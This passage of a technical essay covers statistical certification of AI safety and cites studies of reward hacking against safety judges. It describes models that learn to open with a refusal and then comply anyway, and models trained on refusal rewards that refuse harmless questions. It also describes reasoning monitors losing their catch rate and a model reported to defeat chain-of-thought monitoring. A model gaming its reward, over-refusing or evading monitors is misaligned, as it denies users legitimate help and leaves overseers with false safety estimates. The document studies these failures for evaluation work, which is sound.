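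Random audits can also fail to separate a good scorer from a bad one. In Ma and Zhao's design-search experiments, two predictors built the same way overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. When each picked its highest-scoring candidate out of 1,000, the first never chose an overrated one and the second always did. The predictors differed only in where their errors fell, and the first predictor's errors fell on candidates it would not have picked anyway.

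Each kind of audit used 120 oracle labels to set a minimum value that selected candidates should fall below at most 20% of the time. Up to 99% of selected candidates fell below the minimum based on random candidates, compared with at most 15% for the minimum based on selected candidates. None of these tasks involved harm, but the same reasoning applies to tasks that do, because it depends only on which items the oracle labels.

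Ma and Zhao also prove that no audit can do better in order of magnitude, although their proof concerns a stronger guarantee, that the selected candidate is almost as good as the best one available. To check that, the auditor has to use the oracle to look for good candidates that the scorer passed over. The proof hides a few valuable candidates in one of many equally large groups, all of which the scorer ranks low. The scores don't show which group it is, so the auditor has to search blindly. The number of oracle labels must then grow in proportion to N/ρ, where ρ is the permitted failure rate. With N = 100, ρ = 1% and a 5% chance of error, even the best possible audit needs at least 1,125 labels on average. Ma and Zhao's audit for this guarantee needs about 60,000, which has the same dependence on N and ρ but a far larger constant.

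A safety evaluator seldom needs the stronger guarantee. If the oracle labels responses only as harmful or safe, no response in the pool is better than a safe one. The proof therefore does not apply to the 299-label audit. A random sample of selected responses still needs at least 299 labels, because if the audit required only 298 clean labels, a system exactly at the 1% limit would pass slightly more than 5% of the time.

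The result holds only for the system the evaluator audited. If the developer changes the scorer, retrains the model or raises N from 100 to 1,000, the selected responses change too, and the evaluator has to repeat the audit. The old labels can still help repair the scorer. In Ma and Zhao's simulations, a damaged predictor became acceptable again after 50 to 530 corrections when the corrections started with its top-rated candidates, but never within 6,400 when the candidates were chosen at random.

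### Safety judges as training rewards

Training with a scorer as the reward is a stronger form of selection because it changes the model itself. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the scorer misses a certain kind of harmful response, that kind gets a high reward, and the model may learn to produce more of it, which researchers call reward hacking.

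Lee and colleagues tested whether this happens with safety judges. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful, and the reward was one minus that probability. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful (11.2%), and it never confidently flagged a safe one. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps. Qwen3Guard, which was not used to compute the reward, rated all the responses.

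Training with the probability reward reduced the amount of missed harm, which is the share of all responses to harmful prompts that are harmful and that Jev confidently passes. It fell in all 11 runs with this reward, significantly in seven, and went from 1.48% to 0.54% in the main Llama run. But the share of the remaining harmful responses that Jev confidently passes mostly rose, because training removed the harm that Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed.

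So the model became safer, but the judge became worse at detecting its harmful responses. Suppose that before training, 10% of responses are harmful and the judge flags 90% of them. After training, 2% are harmful and the judge flags 70% of them. If there are no false alarms, the flag rate falls from 9% to 1.4%. An evaluator who divides the new flag rate by the old true positive rate of 90% would estimate a failure rate of 1.6%, and would certify the model as meeting a 1.8% limit even though its true failure rate is 2%.

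The Llama results show that the form of the reward mattered as much as the judge. Each condition had two main runs. HarmBench and StrongREJECT used their own scorers, and lower scores are safer on both.

| Reward | HarmBench attack success | StrongREJECT score | Amount of missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 0.018 | not applicable |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 0.009, 0.013 | fell |
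| Jev's probability, plus a reward for helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 0.004, 0.006 | fell |
| Jev's verdict as yes or no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 0.021, 0.022 | rose in both runs |
| WildGuard's probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 0.046, 0.031 | flat, or rose, depending on the reference |

Converting Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward raised missed harm by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that more groups of responses received identical rewards, from which the model learns nothing. This happened to 92% of the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. HarmBench results still improved, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have accepted the yes-or-no reward.

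The result for WildGuard is more worrying, although it comes mainly from one run. Missed harm did not change when measured with Qwen3Guard, but it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% when measured with a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability reward. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged, people judged only 13.3% harmful (95% interval 5% to 23%), so the reference judges had greatly overestimated how much harm Jev missed. But the human labels are also uncertain, because the annotators agreed poorly (κ = 0.21) and did not both independently label any of the confident misses harmful. People seem to disagree about whether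 much of what Jev misses is harmful.

### Rewards for refusing

A reward based on detecting refusals is even cheaper and much easier to exploit. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, acted as the oracle and judged whether each output exploited the reward instead of doing the task.

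The reward rose steadily during training while the quality of the answers fell. The oracle classed 42.6% of the smallest model's outputs as reward hacking, and 48.1% when the training data included ambiguous requests. Larger models had lower rates (18.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version), but 54.9% of that model's answers were still worse than before this training. The most common problem was refusing harmless questions.

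Comparing answers with reference answers helped more than making the model larger. It cut the rate to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest, and average quality improved at every size. Adding a keyword check for details from the image pushed the smallest model's rate back up to 27.7%, because the model could earn the extra reward by mentioning objects without using them as evidence. Adding an unreliable check to a scorer gives the model more to exploit.

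Yao and colleagues also ran an extreme test in which one exact refusal phrase scored +5 and every other response scored −1. The oracle classified 45.5% to 68% of outputs as hacking, depending on the training algorithm and model size. In the worst case, 86.1% of answers to harmless questions got worse.

A model that refuses everything causes no harm of this kind, so its harm certificate is true, but the certificate is almost worthless because a developer can get it with a useless model. The greater danger is the pattern that appeared under WildGuard, in which the model learns the wording of a refusal and complies anyway, because a phrase list would then report a failure rate near zero. Evaluators who certify a model trained with refusal rewards should therefore report how often it refuses harmless requests, and have the oracle read complete responses.

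### Training against a monitor

The same problem can affect a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Suppose the monitor looks for shortcuts, tricks that earn a good grade without doing the task. At first, the model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. The developer then trains it with a penalty for any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. Afterwards, it takes 80 shortcuts and mentions 40.

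If the monitor flags every mention of a shortcut, it catches 90% of shortcuts before the penalty and 50% after it. Its flags fall by more than half, although the model takes only a fifth fewer shortcuts. Testing the monitor again on old examples would not reveal the lower catch rate, because the monitor itself has not changed.

Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that its model's reasoning stays useful for monitoring, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in the blogger thezvi's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*. It does use the monitors' findings to fix flaws in its training environments. thezvi thinks practices like these have not put enough pressure on models to do serious damage so far, though monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure from training. thezvi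 also notes that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has an incentive to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

### Why the certificate needs its own labels

The evidence that Jev can work as a reward is fairly good. Missed harm fell in every run that used Jev's probability as the reward, and Llama improved on two outside benchmarks. When the reward included the helpfulness term, the Llama models also gave better answers than the original, winning 59% and 53% of comparisons. But the evidence covers only one commercial judge and two small models, and training updated only a small add-on to each model. The yes-or-no version of Jev and the open alternative both showed signs of trouble under the same conditions. A developer can reasonably train with a judge like this if they use something else to evaluate the result.

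A second cheap scorer is not independent enough to do that alone. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of them, compared with about three if its errors were independent of Jev's, and WildGuard missed 16. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed after training, people labelled ten harmful, and two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of the ten. Training against one judge can therefore shift a model toward harmful responses that other judges also miss. Lee and colleagues recommend using two reference judges during training and having people audit what remains.

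To certify a system, the evaluator needs oracle labels on a fresh random sample of its responses, drawn after all training and selection have ended. A cheap scorer, even the one used as the reward, may still reduce the number of labels needed if the evaluator measures the scorer's errors on that sample.

The certification test must not be used to select models either, because repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each failing exactly 1% of the time, to a test that wrongly passes such a model 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each test may have only a 0.25% chance of a false pass, so the zero-failure rule requires 597 clean labels per version instead of 299.
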